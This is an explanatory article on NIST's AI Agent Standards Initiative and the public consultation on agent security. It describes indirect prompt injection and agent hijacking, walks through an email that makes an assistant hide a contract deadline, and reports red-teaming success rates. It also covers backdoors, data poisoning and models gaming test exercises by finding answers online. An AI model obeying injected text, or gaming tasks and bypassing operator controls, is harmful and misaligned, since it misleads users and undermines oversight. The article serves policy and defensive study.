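# The NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative

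## What is the AI Agent Standards Initiative?

The AI Agent Standards Initiative is a US government programme to make AI agents secure, trustworthy and able to work with one another and other software. An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce, announced the programme on 17 February 2026 through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The initiative creates no legal duties. NIST wants companies and open-source developers to agree on technical rules for agents, and it supports this work by doing research, publishing guidance and holding meetings.

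The initiative's founding document, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, consists of four paragraphs and a list. NIST writes that agents can already work for hours by themselves, write and debug code, manage email and calendars, and shop, but that how useful they become depends on whether they can reach outside systems and private data. If people cannot rely on agents, or agents cannot connect to the services they need, NIST expects slower adoption and a fragmented market. It gives no figures for either risk, so the document is more useful as a statement of purpose than as an analysis of the problem.

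NIST divided the work into three "pillars":

1. Help industry develop standards for agents, and support US leadership in the international bodies that adopt standards.
2. Encourage communities of developers to write and maintain open-source protocols for agents. A protocol is a set of rules by which programs exchange messages; open-source means that anyone may read, use and change the code.
3. Advance research on the security and identity of agents, so that people can put them to new uses and more sectors of the economy can adopt them.

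NIST promised to "facilitate" standards and "foster" protocols, which leaves the drafting to companies and developers. Research is the part that NIST can do with its own staff. Some of that work began before the launch. CAISI had asked the public about agent security in January, and a concept paper on agent identity was already open for comment. In its February notice, NIST brought both under the initiative and promised listening sessions, starting in April, on what holds back adoption in particular sectors.

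### What counts as an agent

In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which defines an agent as a system that can interact with an environment, receive information and act by itself in pursuit of a specified goal. An agent typically combines at least one generative AI model, which produces text, code or other output, with scaffolding, the ordinary software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions and carries out its actions. Larger systems may contain several sub-agents and software to coordinate them.

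Suppose someone types, "Move my dentist appointment to next week." A basic chatbot can draft an email for the person to send. An agent with access to the person's calendar and email can reschedule the appointment itself. The model first requests to read the calendar. The scaffolding executes the request and returns the result, which shows that Tuesday and Thursday afternoons are free. The model then writes an email to the dental practice, and the scaffolding sends it. When the practice replies, the model reads the reply and requests a change to the calendar entry. This cycle continues until the model treats the job as done or the scaffolding stops it.

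A chatbot and an agent may use the same model. They differ in what the surrounding software lets the model do, and therefore in how much harm a mistake can do. A clumsy draft from a chatbot wastes a minute of the user's time, while an agent that misreads the practice's reply may cancel the appointment. The distinction isn't always clear in practice, since many products that companies sell as chatbots can also search the web or run code.

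Even this small errand may involve a calendar from one company, email from another and a booking system from a third. Interoperability means that these systems can work together without someone building a special connection for every pair. This is the practical reason for common standards, and it is stronger for a business whose agents have to use hundreds of internal systems.

### Why NIST's standards are voluntary

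NIST began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. It still calibrates instruments, supplies reference materials and distributes official time, and it also publishes widely used guidance on cybersecurity. It is a non-regulatory agency. US agencies can impose binding rules on businesses only where Congress has authorized them to, and Congress has given NIST no general power to regulate the companies that build or use AI. NIST cannot license an AI agent, order a company to withdraw one or fine anybody for ignoring its advice.

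A standard is an agreed technical specification, a guideline is advice on good practice, and a regulation is a rule with legal force. For example, all three could address how an agent identifies itself to a website. A standard could specify the format of a digital credential so that every website can read it. A guideline could advise businesses to give each agent its own credential and cancel it when the job ends. A regulation could require businesses to do this and penalize those that refuse.

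A voluntary standard is one that nobody has to follow unless a law, a contract or a buyer requires it. Commercial pressure to follow one can still be strong. For example, a firm whose agent uses an unusual credential may find that no website accepts it.

The administration chose this approach deliberately. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told an awards ceremony on 27 May 2025 that people wanted somewhere to go to learn whether anyone had checked a model, and added, "we're not going to regulate it." Consistent with this, the centre's present description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, directs its staff to help industry develop "voluntary standards" and to reach "voluntary agreements" with AI developers and evaluators.

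### Who does what

CAISI leads the initiative. It issued the January request for information and took on the listening sessions. CAISI is also the main point of contact in the US government for companies that want to have their AI systems tested or do joint research on them. Outside the initiative, it mostly does evaluations, such as one of the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

The Information Technology Laboratory (ITL), one of NIST's five laboratories, is CAISI's partner inside the agency. It houses the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which works with companies to build example solutions to security problems. NIST credits the paper on agent identity and authorization to ITL in its launch notice but links it to the NCCoE in other texts. Both are correct because the NCCoE is part of ITL.

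The National Science Foundation (NSF), an agency outside the Department of Commerce, funds research, mostly at universities. NSF's *Super Intelligence* describes the agency as a major federal funder of work on AI. NIST named NSF as a collaborator on the initiative, but the launch notice does not give it a specific task or identify the "other interagency partners."

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

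The centre that launched the initiative began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in November 2023. In June 2025 Lutnick announced plans to reform it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It stayed within NIST, as NIST (2025) told its staff and advisers, and became industry's point of contact for testing and joint research on commercial AI.

The latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), follows from President Trump's objection to the word "artificial", which he had voiced since July 2025. On 22 September 2026 he told the United Nations General Assembly that US documents would replace it with "super". On 29 September he signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). It directs the executive branch, as far as the law permits, to write "Super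 Intelligence" and "SI" for "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", and says the branch "will not acknowledge" the older terms (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*).

NIST's long-standing topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by 30 September, the day after the order. The incident-handling practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October use the name CAISSI. Later that month, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described the centre as "recently renamed". The centre's name therefore almost certainly changed between 29 September and 16 October 2026, and the order is the obvious cause.

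The centre's work continued under the new name. Its main task is now described in almost the same words NIST used in June 2025, with "SI systems" in place of "AI systems". The project behind FedScoop's story also began before the name changed. Scale AI announced its research partnership with the centre in February 2025, when the centre was still the Safety Institute. In October 2026 the partnership produced its first benchmark, a set of 600 chemistry questions that test how AI models handle knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses.

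An "SI agent" in a NIST text is an AI agent, and the term doesn't imply that it is more intelligent than people. Under the order, SI means whatever US law already defines as AI, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. That definition, which govinfo publishes in Title 15 of the US Code, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that humans have set. It includes a simple program that sorts loan applications as well as the most capable agent. The new term can easily mislead because researchers and AI companies usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

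The order also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence. Until Congress acts, the existing definition applies. Agencies do not have to change documents they have already issued, as Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) notes, so the February notice still uses the term "AI agents", while NIST's autumn publications use "SI agents". The order also sets no deadline for completing the switch, and Giella found some federal agencies still writing "AI" in early December.

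### Authentication, authorization and delegation

Much of the initiative's technical work concerns identity and uses three recurring terms. Authentication is proving the identity of a person or program. Authorization is deciding what an authenticated person or program may do. Delegation is giving an agent part of the authority of a person or another agent, while keeping the agent distinguishable from the delegator.

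In the dentist example, the practice's booking system authenticates the agent by checking its credential. It then applies an authorization rule that lets the agent move an appointment but not open the patient's medical record. Delegation links the agent to the patient, so the booking system can identify both the agent that made the change and the patient it acted for.

In the simplest arrangement, the patient gives the agent their password and the agent logs in as the patient. The booking system cannot distinguish between them, and the agent can do everything the patient can. The NCCoE's concept paper discusses ways to avoid this.

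### Milestones in 2026

The dates below cover the initiative itself and NIST's related work on agents, together with the order that changed the names.

- January: CAISI issues its request for information on agent security. The American National Standards Institute, which coordinates voluntary standards in the US, publicises it on 15 January in ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026).
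- February: the NCCoE publishes its concept paper on agent identity and authorization.
- 17 February: CAISI launches the AI Agent Standards Initiative.
- 9 March: the deadline for answers to the request for information.
- 2 April: the deadline for comments on the concept paper.
- April: the planned start of CAISI's listening sessions.
- 14 May: NIST holds a workshop on managing AI incidents, with more than 400 participants.
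- 29 September: President Trump signs the order on "Super Intelligence".
- Late September or October: the NCCoE releases a summary of the comments on its concept paper, which NIST lists among its autumn news.
- 16 October: CAISSI, NSA and CISA publish their key practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of agents.
- 2 November: NIST announces its report on the May workshop in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).
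- 9 November: NIST (2026) releases a draft report on attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them.
- 18 December: the closing date for comments on that draft.

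## What security problems do AI agents add to those of ordinary software?

An AI agent is mostly ordinary software and has the same weaknesses. A bug in the login code can let a stranger in, and careless handling of memory can let an attacker run their own code. CAISI set such flaws aside in its January 2026 *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* and asked about the risks that come from having a machine-learning model inside the system.

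CAISI named three additional problems. An attacker may feed the model hostile data, either during training or while it works. Someone may plant a backdoor in the model. And a model that nobody has tampered with may still damage confidentiality (keeping data from those who should not see it), integrity (keeping data and systems free of unauthorised changes) or availability (keeping systems working).

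### How the three risks arise

Models learn from very large collections of text, much of it from the public web. An attacker who gets text into such a collection can influence what the model learns. Security researchers call this data poisoning. Control of "a few dozen training samples" can be enough, said Alina Oprea of Northeastern University, who co-wrote NIST's catalogue of these attacks, according to GovCIO's *AI Risk Framework Can Help Mitigate Machine-Learning Threats*.

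Attacking a model at run time is easier still, because the attacker only has to write something that the model will read. Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction even though the writer has no right to instruct it. The injection is indirect when the attacker hides the text in a web page, email or file. In agent hijacking, an attacker uses indirect prompt injection to make an agent take harmful actions, such as sending the attacker money.

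A backdoor is a behaviour that someone deliberately builds into a model and that stays dormant until a trigger, such as a rare phrase, appears. An attacker can plant one by poisoning the training data, and a dishonest employee at the developer could do it more directly. Until the trigger appears, the model can pass every test. Ordinary programs can have backdoors too, but a reviewer can at least read their code. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can inspect in the same way, so a company that downloads a model has to put a lot of trust in its supplier.

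The remaining risk can arise without an attacker. CAISI's notice gives the example of specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the wording of its goal in a way the person who set it did not want. CAISI found mild cases when it tested models on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises in which the agent proves success by submitting a secret string of text. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved exercises three times by finding answers or walkthroughs online, and OpenAI's o3 did so once. This harmed nobody, though it distorted the test results. An agent that takes shortcuts with real systems could do more damage, for example by deleting the backups when told to free up disk space.

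*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October, gives the official name "SI control incident" to significant actions by an agent that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, when neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take them. The policies may be explicit or implicit, so an action can count even if the operator never thought to forbid it. The definition excludes hijacking, because a hijacked agent is following an attacker's instructions.

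### Why a language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

A language model reads its input as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text turned into numbers. The scaffolding builds this sequence from the developer's instructions, the user's request and the tools' output, such as the contents of an inbox. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 technical blog post by CAISI's staff, identifies this mixing as the root of agent hijacking. Attackers exploit it by creating a resource that looks like normal data but contains instructions.

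Developers mark where each part of the input begins and train models to give some parts more authority than others, a method called instruction hierarchy. But the markers are also part of the input, and the model follows them only because it was trained to. The right wording can sometimes overcome that training.

Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection. An attacker types a database command into a web form that asks for, say, a name, and a badly written website passes it to the database, which executes it. Programmers found a dependable way to prevent this. The website sends its own command separately from the text the user typed, so the database never treats that text as a command. Language models have no equally general remedy. A model must interpret an email to summarise it, and the hidden instruction is in the same language as the rest of the email. Users also want agents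 to act on what they read. Someone who says "deal with the requests in my inbox" has asked the agent to follow instructions written by other people, and the agent may follow the wrong ones.

### An email that hijacks an assistant

An attacker may need little more than an email to manipulate an AI agent. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, tested a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One message in the inbox looks like marketing but contains instructions for the assistant to mark another email, about a contract deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary.

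The scaffolding fetches the messages and puts them into the model's input. If the attack works, the model treats the attacker's text as part of its task and requests the change. The scaffolding receives a valid request from the model and carries it out. The user then gets a summary that doesn't mention the contract, so the user misses the deadline.

None of the usual defences has anything to object to:

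- **Login.** The user logged in properly and the assistant has valid access to the mailbox. The attacker never logs in, since anyone can send an email.
- **Encryption.** It stops outsiders from reading or altering the message on its way. The hostile message arrives exactly as the attacker wrote it.
- **Malware scanning.** A scanner looks for harmful programs and suspicious files, and this message consists of ordinary sentences.

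A spam filter might discard the email, but only by luck. Narrower permissions would reduce the damage. An assistant with read-only access to mail could not mark the message as read, but it could still omit the deadline from its summary. Loose permissions increase the damage, and Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) warns that unsafe configuration can turn one manipulated prompt into a wider breach.

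### How often hijacking works

The centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, used AgentDojo for the January 2025 blog post. This public test by researchers at ETH Zurich simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging service Slack and a bank. The agent gets a legitimate task and, while doing it, reads data that contains an instruction to do something else. The hijacking succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

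The centre tested the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the most resistant models on AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Staff and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the office tasks and testing them on others they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings. The increase came entirely from better attacks, so a low attack success rate on a published test may mean little more than that the model resists published attacks.

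Repeating an attack also made it more likely to succeed. Across five malicious tasks, from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing and deleting files for ransom, the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly succeed. The 80% figure therefore suggests that the agent resisted some attacks quite reliably, while others needed only a few more tries.

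These experiments used simulated tools and a single model, now two years old. They also largely left the evaluation of defences to future work. One such defence, requiring a person to approve every outgoing payment, could keep a company from losing money even if its agent were hijacked.

In September 2025 CAISI evaluated models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and found them more vulnerable to hijacking than leading US models. In some cases, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attackers more easily tricked the DeepSeek models into sending phishing emails, running malware and giving away users' login credentials. Such a comparison helps a buyer choose between models, but it doesn't establish whether the better one is safe enough for the job.

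Dziemian and colleagues, who include staff of CAISI, the UK institute and several AI companies, took their data from the competition in that title. Gray Swan, an AI security company, hosted it and offered $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that used tools such as email or shopping services, 15 with coding agents and 8 with agents that operated a computer through its screen. Participants had to make the agent take a specified harmful action. In most scenarios they also had to keep the agent's final answer from revealing the attack, because users tend to read the answer and not the long record of what the agent did.

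Participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Every model failed at times, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not reliably safer. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the scenarios and on several model families. CAISI reports that attacks that succeeded against more resistant models were especially likely to work on less resistant ones, but not the other way round.

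Even a 0.5% success rate is a concern for an agent that reads email from strangers all day. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, an attacker would need about 140 attempts for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, and sending 140 emails costs almost nothing. Real attempts are not independent, but successes in the competition kept rising roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

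Dziemian and colleagues describe their figures as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. Participants could see the whole conversation before they attacked and knew exactly which action to trigger, while a real attacker would often have to guess. That is a fair reason to expect lower rates outside the competition, but "upper bound" is too strong, because attacks that did harm but were visible in the final answer usually counted as failures, as did every attempt that participants never submitted for judging. Participants submitted only 67,634 attempts, about 13% of which succeeded.

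The competition also left out attacks that develop over several exchanges, and the organisers switched off extended reasoning for most of the models. Companies have since released newer models, so the ranking is of limited use for choosing one in December 2026. The overall success rate may be less specific to this competition. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier contest that collected 1.8 million attacks on agents running on 22 models. More than 60,000 succeeded, which is again about 3%, although the two contests set different tasks.

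### What NIST's proof about fixed safeguards establishes

On 9 June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that no fixed set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every hostile prompt. Guardrails are the rules, filters and monitors meant to keep a system within its operator's policy. Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, set out the argument in a manuscript, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev 2025), and published it in the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026 (Vassilev 2026). The argument adapts the incompleteness theorem, in which Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

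Vassilev first assumes an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. Its policy forbids some prompts, and there must be infinitely many of these, because adding a harmless sentence to the front of the longest one would otherwise make a longer forbidden one. Vassilev represents the guardrails as a "checker", a program that takes a statement and a proposed proof and accepts them only if the statement is true and the proof is valid.

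The proof then runs as follows:

1. Choose a large number *n*. For a forbidden prompt *x*, consider the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits."
2. There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement is true for infinitely many of them.
3. Write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first *x* for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
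4. This program can be short. Apart from a fixed amount of code it has to contain only the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits. For large enough *n*, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits.
5. If the program ever output a prompt, that prompt would have a short program after all, and the checker would have accepted a false statement. So the program never outputs anything, and the checker never confirms any of the true statements in step 2.

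This is a sound way to show that no checker can establish some truths about forbidden prompts. Vassilev concludes from it that some hostile prompts will evade any policy, but the argument has a gap. These truths concern the length of the shortest program that can produce a prompt, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing that length. A filter that blocks everything would stop every attack, though it would also make the system useless. A defender needs to know whether a filter can stop all the harmful prompts and still let the harmless ones through, and the proof does not address this.

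*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, a theory paper from November 2026, examines guardrails that inspect programs before an agent runs them. It shows that if "dangerous" is defined by what a program does when it runs, no automatic guardrail can block every dangerous program without also blocking some harmless ones. It also shows that a finite blacklist always misses some dangerous programs, because there are infinitely many of them. These results support NIST's general message, though they are about programs and not prompts.

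Real models accept prompts only up to a maximum length, called the context window, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev offers a second version of the theorem for this case, which assumes that there are far fewer rules than potentially hostile prompts. Because the number of prompts is finite, a complete list of forbidden ones could exist in principle, but Vassilev points out that there are not enough resources on Earth to test every string that fits in a modern context window.

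The proof does not give a way to find the prompts that get through, so attackers have to search for them. Defenders can search too, and when they find such a prompt and add a rule against it, attackers have to look for another. NIST therefore recommends that organisations keep "red teams" (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), update guardrails as new attacks turn up, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev describes the aim as making new attacks cost more than attackers can afford.

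This advice is sensible, but the theorem can't show that it will work. The theorem applies to the updated guardrails as well as the old ones, and it doesn't show how much harder each update makes the next attack. The centre's own experiment is better evidence for continuous testing. The best known attack succeeded in 11% of attempts against a model, and a new attack succeeded in 81% against the same model.

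### How the November 2026 draft classifies attacks on agents

Security teams also need common names for these attacks, so that a test result or an incident report means the same thing to everyone. NIST has published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning for several years. The 2025 edition sorts attacks on generative AI into evasion, poisoning, privacy and misuse. Evasion means changing an input so that the model gets it wrong. Privacy attacks extract information that should stay secret.

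*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft dated 9 November 2026 by Vassilev, Oprea, Maia Hamin and two other co-authors (SP 2400-102), concentrates on agents. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when they happen, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. The email attack described above happens after deployment, against an agent with a generative model. The attacker wants the agent to act against its user's interests, can control one message, and may know nothing about the model. A poisoning attack could have the same goal, but it would happen during training and require control over training data. Checking training data will therefore not stop the email attack, nor will filtering email repair a poisoned model.

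The draft also has a new index just for attacks on agents. NIST says the index allows precise references to individual entries, so a buyer could ask a supplier for test results on a particular attack instead of a general promise of security. Vassilev made a similar case for the 2025 edition's index, which he expected to help companies build products that check compliance.

Classifying threats by attackers' goals and knowledge works well for hostile data and planted backdoors, but poorly for an untampered model that pursues the wrong objective, because there is no attacker. NIST's October practices on control incidents are more useful for that risk, but they are meant mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and most businesses that use agents do neither.

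## What did NIST ask the public about agent security?

CAISI published its request for information on 8 January 2026 in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of official notices. Anyone could answer through regulations.gov, under docket number NIST-2025-0035, until 9 March. The notice has 24 questions in five groups. It doesn't mention the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which launched almost six weeks later. After the launch, NIST used the programme's web page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), to invite answers "to shape the Initiative".

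### Legal basis and purpose

CAISI cited two sections of federal law, both in Title 15 of the U.S. Code. Section 278h-1 lets NIST support research, best practices and voluntary standards for trustworthy AI, including work on AI systems' ability to withstand attacks. Section 272 lists NIST's general functions, such as helping industry improve its products and running a clearinghouse for technical information. Neither section lets NIST impose rules on developers. The passage on AI also describes only what NIST "may" do, so CAISI had no duty to act on the answers.

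CAISI mainly wanted responses from companies that develop agents, organisations that deploy them, and computer security researchers. It asked for case studies and practical recommendations as well as opinions. According to NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, the responses would inform "voluntary guidelines and best practices" and the centre's own research and tests of agents. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues later summarised the responses in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026).

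CAISI probably missed some evidence because of its rule on publishing comments. It said it would post all relevant comments online without redaction, and warned people to leave out confidential business information. A company whose agent had leaked customer data would know a lot about agent security, but it had little reason to describe the leak in public. Section 272 bars government agencies from using information that NIST receives for its work on cyber risks to critical infrastructure to regulate anyone, but CAISI didn't tell respondents that this protection covered their comments.

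The news site MeriTalk described the request as part of the Trump administration's effort to move NIST from evaluating existential risks towards security practices and measurement. But CAISI still listed models that pursue "misaligned objectives" among the risks, and the request's background section warned that security flaws in agents might one day contribute to catastrophic harm, for example through chemical or biological weapons. None of the 24 questions mentions such weapons.

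### Which systems were in scope

CAISI limited the request to agents that can affect "external state", which it explained as "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". The test concerns what a system is able to do, whatever it happens to do on a given day. Three cases show how it works:

- **A chatbot that only writes replies is out of scope.** It may give terrible advice about a company's database, but nothing happens to the database unless a person follows the advice.
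- **A document-search assistant is out of scope too.** Suppose an employee asks about parental leave. The software finds relevant passages in the company's files and adds them to the model's input, and the model writes an answer. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker could hide instructions in one of the files and so corrupt the answer, but the assistant can't change the files or anything else.
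- **A coding agent that deploys software is in scope.** Asked to fix the checkout page of an online shop, it edits the code, runs tests and installs the new version on the shop's servers. That version stays there after the agent stops, and if it charges customers twice, it will go on doing so until somebody notices.

CAISI accepted material on chatbots and document search where it bore directly on the security of agents. A small change can turn one of these products into an agent. For example, if a company lets its document-search assistant submit leave requests as well, the assistant can alter personnel records, and a hostile file becomes more dangerous.

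The test works better for damage to data and systems than for leaks. Suppose an agent can read a company's files and open web pages but can't edit anything. An attacker could trick it into opening a web address that contains a password from one of the files, which would reveal the password to whoever runs that website without changing anything in the company's systems. The wording doesn't settle whether the test covers this agent. A generous reading would count the copy on the attacker's server as a persistent change, and it would be odd to leave the agent out, since CAISI named confidentiality as one of the things at risk.

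CAISI seems to have meant the test to apply only to this inquiry. When NIST, NSA and CISA defined agents in October, they reused the notice's description of a model with scaffolding and tools almost word for word, but did not require that an agent be able to make persistent changes outside itself.

### What CAISI excluded

CAISI excluded chatbots, document search, ordinary software flaws, and general information on the security of generative AI. These limits kept the subject manageable. It also excluded the misuse of agents to carry out cyberattacks, which left a larger gap.

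Hijacking and misuse call for different defences. When an attacker hijacks an agent, the person running it is a victim and can try to prevent the harm by restricting the agent's permissions or insisting on approving its actions. Someone who deliberately uses an agent to break into a hospital's network won't take these precautions, so prevention depends on the company that made the model and on the hospital.

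For model developers, CAISI referred to the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of voluntary guidelines with an appendix on cyber misuse. The guidelines cover everything from identifying possible misuse to monitoring and responding to it. But they were still a draft when CAISI cited them a year later, and they describe safeguards against misuse as "often brittle", because models trained to refuse a harmful request will often comply if someone rewords it.

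Agent security has become more urgent since January. In February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack with stolen passwords, according to *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress. CISA's 1 December alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), reported "numerous" US incidents in which attackers had used agents to automate stages of an intrusion. The targets included federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure.

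CISA found that these tools make attackers faster and let them reach more targets, but that the techniques and the weaknesses they exploit are not new. It therefore repeats familiar advice to install security updates promptly, keep permissions to a minimum, and divide networks into separate parts. That advice helps a hospital protect itself, but it doesn't cover what companies that sell agents should do about customers who use them for attacks. CAISI's request could have collected evidence on that question.

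### The five groups of questions

CAISI asked respondents with little time to concentrate on nine of the questions. The table paraphrases all 24.

| Group | Priority questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threats | 1(a) threats that ordinary software does not face; 1(d) how threats have changed and may change | 1(b) differences between models, tools and settings; 1(c) effect on adoption; 1(e) systems of several agents |
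| 2. Security practices | 2(a) available controls and their maturity; 2(e) relevance of existing cybersecurity guidance | 2(b) when controls work better or worse; 2(c) how controls may need to change; 2(d) patches and updates |
| 3. Assessment | 3(a) ways to find weaknesses and detect incidents; 3(b) how to assess a particular agent | 3(c) information from model developers; 3(d) documentation for users |
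| 4. Deployment environments | 4(a) limits on an agent's access; 4(b) safer environments and undoing actions; 4(d) monitoring | 4(c) dealings with outside people, machines and agents; 4(e) agents on the open internet |
| 5. Further considerations | None | 5(a) help with adopting security practices; 5(b) where government should help; 5(c) research needs; 5(d) other countries' approaches; 5(e) lessons from other fields |

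In Question 1(a), NIST asked about threats to agents that ordinary software does not face. This question matters most because the case for separate guidance depends on the answer. NIST can point companies to its existing advice if the main problems are weak passwords and careless permissions, but it needs to write new guidance if the main danger is hijacking.

Answers to question 1(e), which is about systems of several agents, would help NIST decide what a security test should cover. Suppose one agent reads invoices that arrive by email and passes a summary to a second agent, which pays them. A hostile instruction in an invoice may reach the second agent through that summary, which it has been set up to trust. Both agents might pass when tested separately but fail when tested together, so a buyer would need results for the whole system.

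In question 2(a), CAISI sorted security controls into three types: changes to the model, such as training it to resist prompt injection; changes to the system around it, such as restricting its tools; and human oversight, such as approval of important actions. CAISI asked how mature each control was in research and in practice. NIST needs to know this to decide what to recommend now and what to leave to researchers, since a control that works in a laboratory may fail when an employee has to approve 200 requests a day.

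In question 2(e), CAISI asked about existing cybersecurity guidance, including ways it may not suit agents. CAISI noted that some organisations already apply least privilege, which means granting only the access a task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. Others use "zero trust" designs, which check every request, including those from inside the company's own network. The choice is between extending the current frameworks and building a new one, and most respondents would favour extending them, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*.

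In question 3(b), NIST asked how to assess a particular agent, which bears on whether it can offer one test for everybody. An agent that sorts holiday photographs and one that pays suppliers may use the same model, but a test for payment theft only makes sense for the agent that makes payments. NIST could publish a common set of tests with extra ones for each use, or explain how companies should design their own.

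NIST raised a harder problem in question 3(c), which is about what model developers should disclose to those who build on their models. A start-up that builds a coding agent on another company's model can test the finished product, but it usually can't see how the developer trained the model or which attacks the developer tried. Learning only that the model resists 99% of attacks isn't much help. The start-up would also want to know who wrote the attacks, how often they repeated each one, and what changed in the latest version of the model.

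Too much detail could help attackers, so CAISI asked which disclosures might create new weaknesses and how developers could share sensitive information safely. An attack that beats a resistant model often works on weaker ones too, so publishing its exact wording could endanger other companies' customers. Responses to these questions would help NIST decide what belongs in a public document and what developers should share only with their business customers, in confidence. CAISI also asked whether the answers differ for open-source models, whose developers may not know who has built on their work.

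**Deployment environments.** The environment is wherever the agent acts, such as a mailbox, a company network or a factory. In question 4(b), CAISI asked how far organisations could already apply "undoes, rollbacks, or negations" to what an agent had done. The notice doesn't define these terms. In the online shop example, engineers could roll back the faulty checkout page by restoring the previous version, perhaps within minutes. They could negate the double charges with refunds, but they couldn't take back the confirmation emails.

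A company could use this distinction to decide when an agent needs permission. It might let the agent do anything that is easy to reverse and require a person's approval for the rest, which would interrupt people far less often than requiring approval for everything. But this only works if the agent can't mistakenly remove the means of undoing its actions. For example, if the coding agent can delete the previous version of the shop, the company may have no version to restore.

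CAISI had already studied monitoring, the subject of question 4(d). In 2025 it held three workshops with practitioners on how to monitor AI systems after release, and participants repeatedly asked for guidance on methods (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems*). The January notice added a question about legal and privacy obstacles. A full record of an email agent's work contains other people's emails, so NIST would have to weigh the record's value in an investigation against the risk of keeping it.

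Among the questions on further considerations, 5(b), on where government help is most urgent, matters most because CAISI can't do everything the other answers might suggest. It could write guidance, run tests or help companies exchange reports of attacks, but each would take staff away from the others. In question 5(e), NIST asked for norms or findings from outside AI and cybersecurity. Aviation's long practice of reporting near misses would be an obvious candidate.

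### What the nine priorities have in common

The priority questions are mostly technical. An organisation could answer most of them from its own experience by describing the attacks it sees, the controls it uses, how it tests an agent, and how it limits and monitors what the agent can reach. Such answers can go fairly directly into a guideline. The list includes none of the five questions about wider policy and research.

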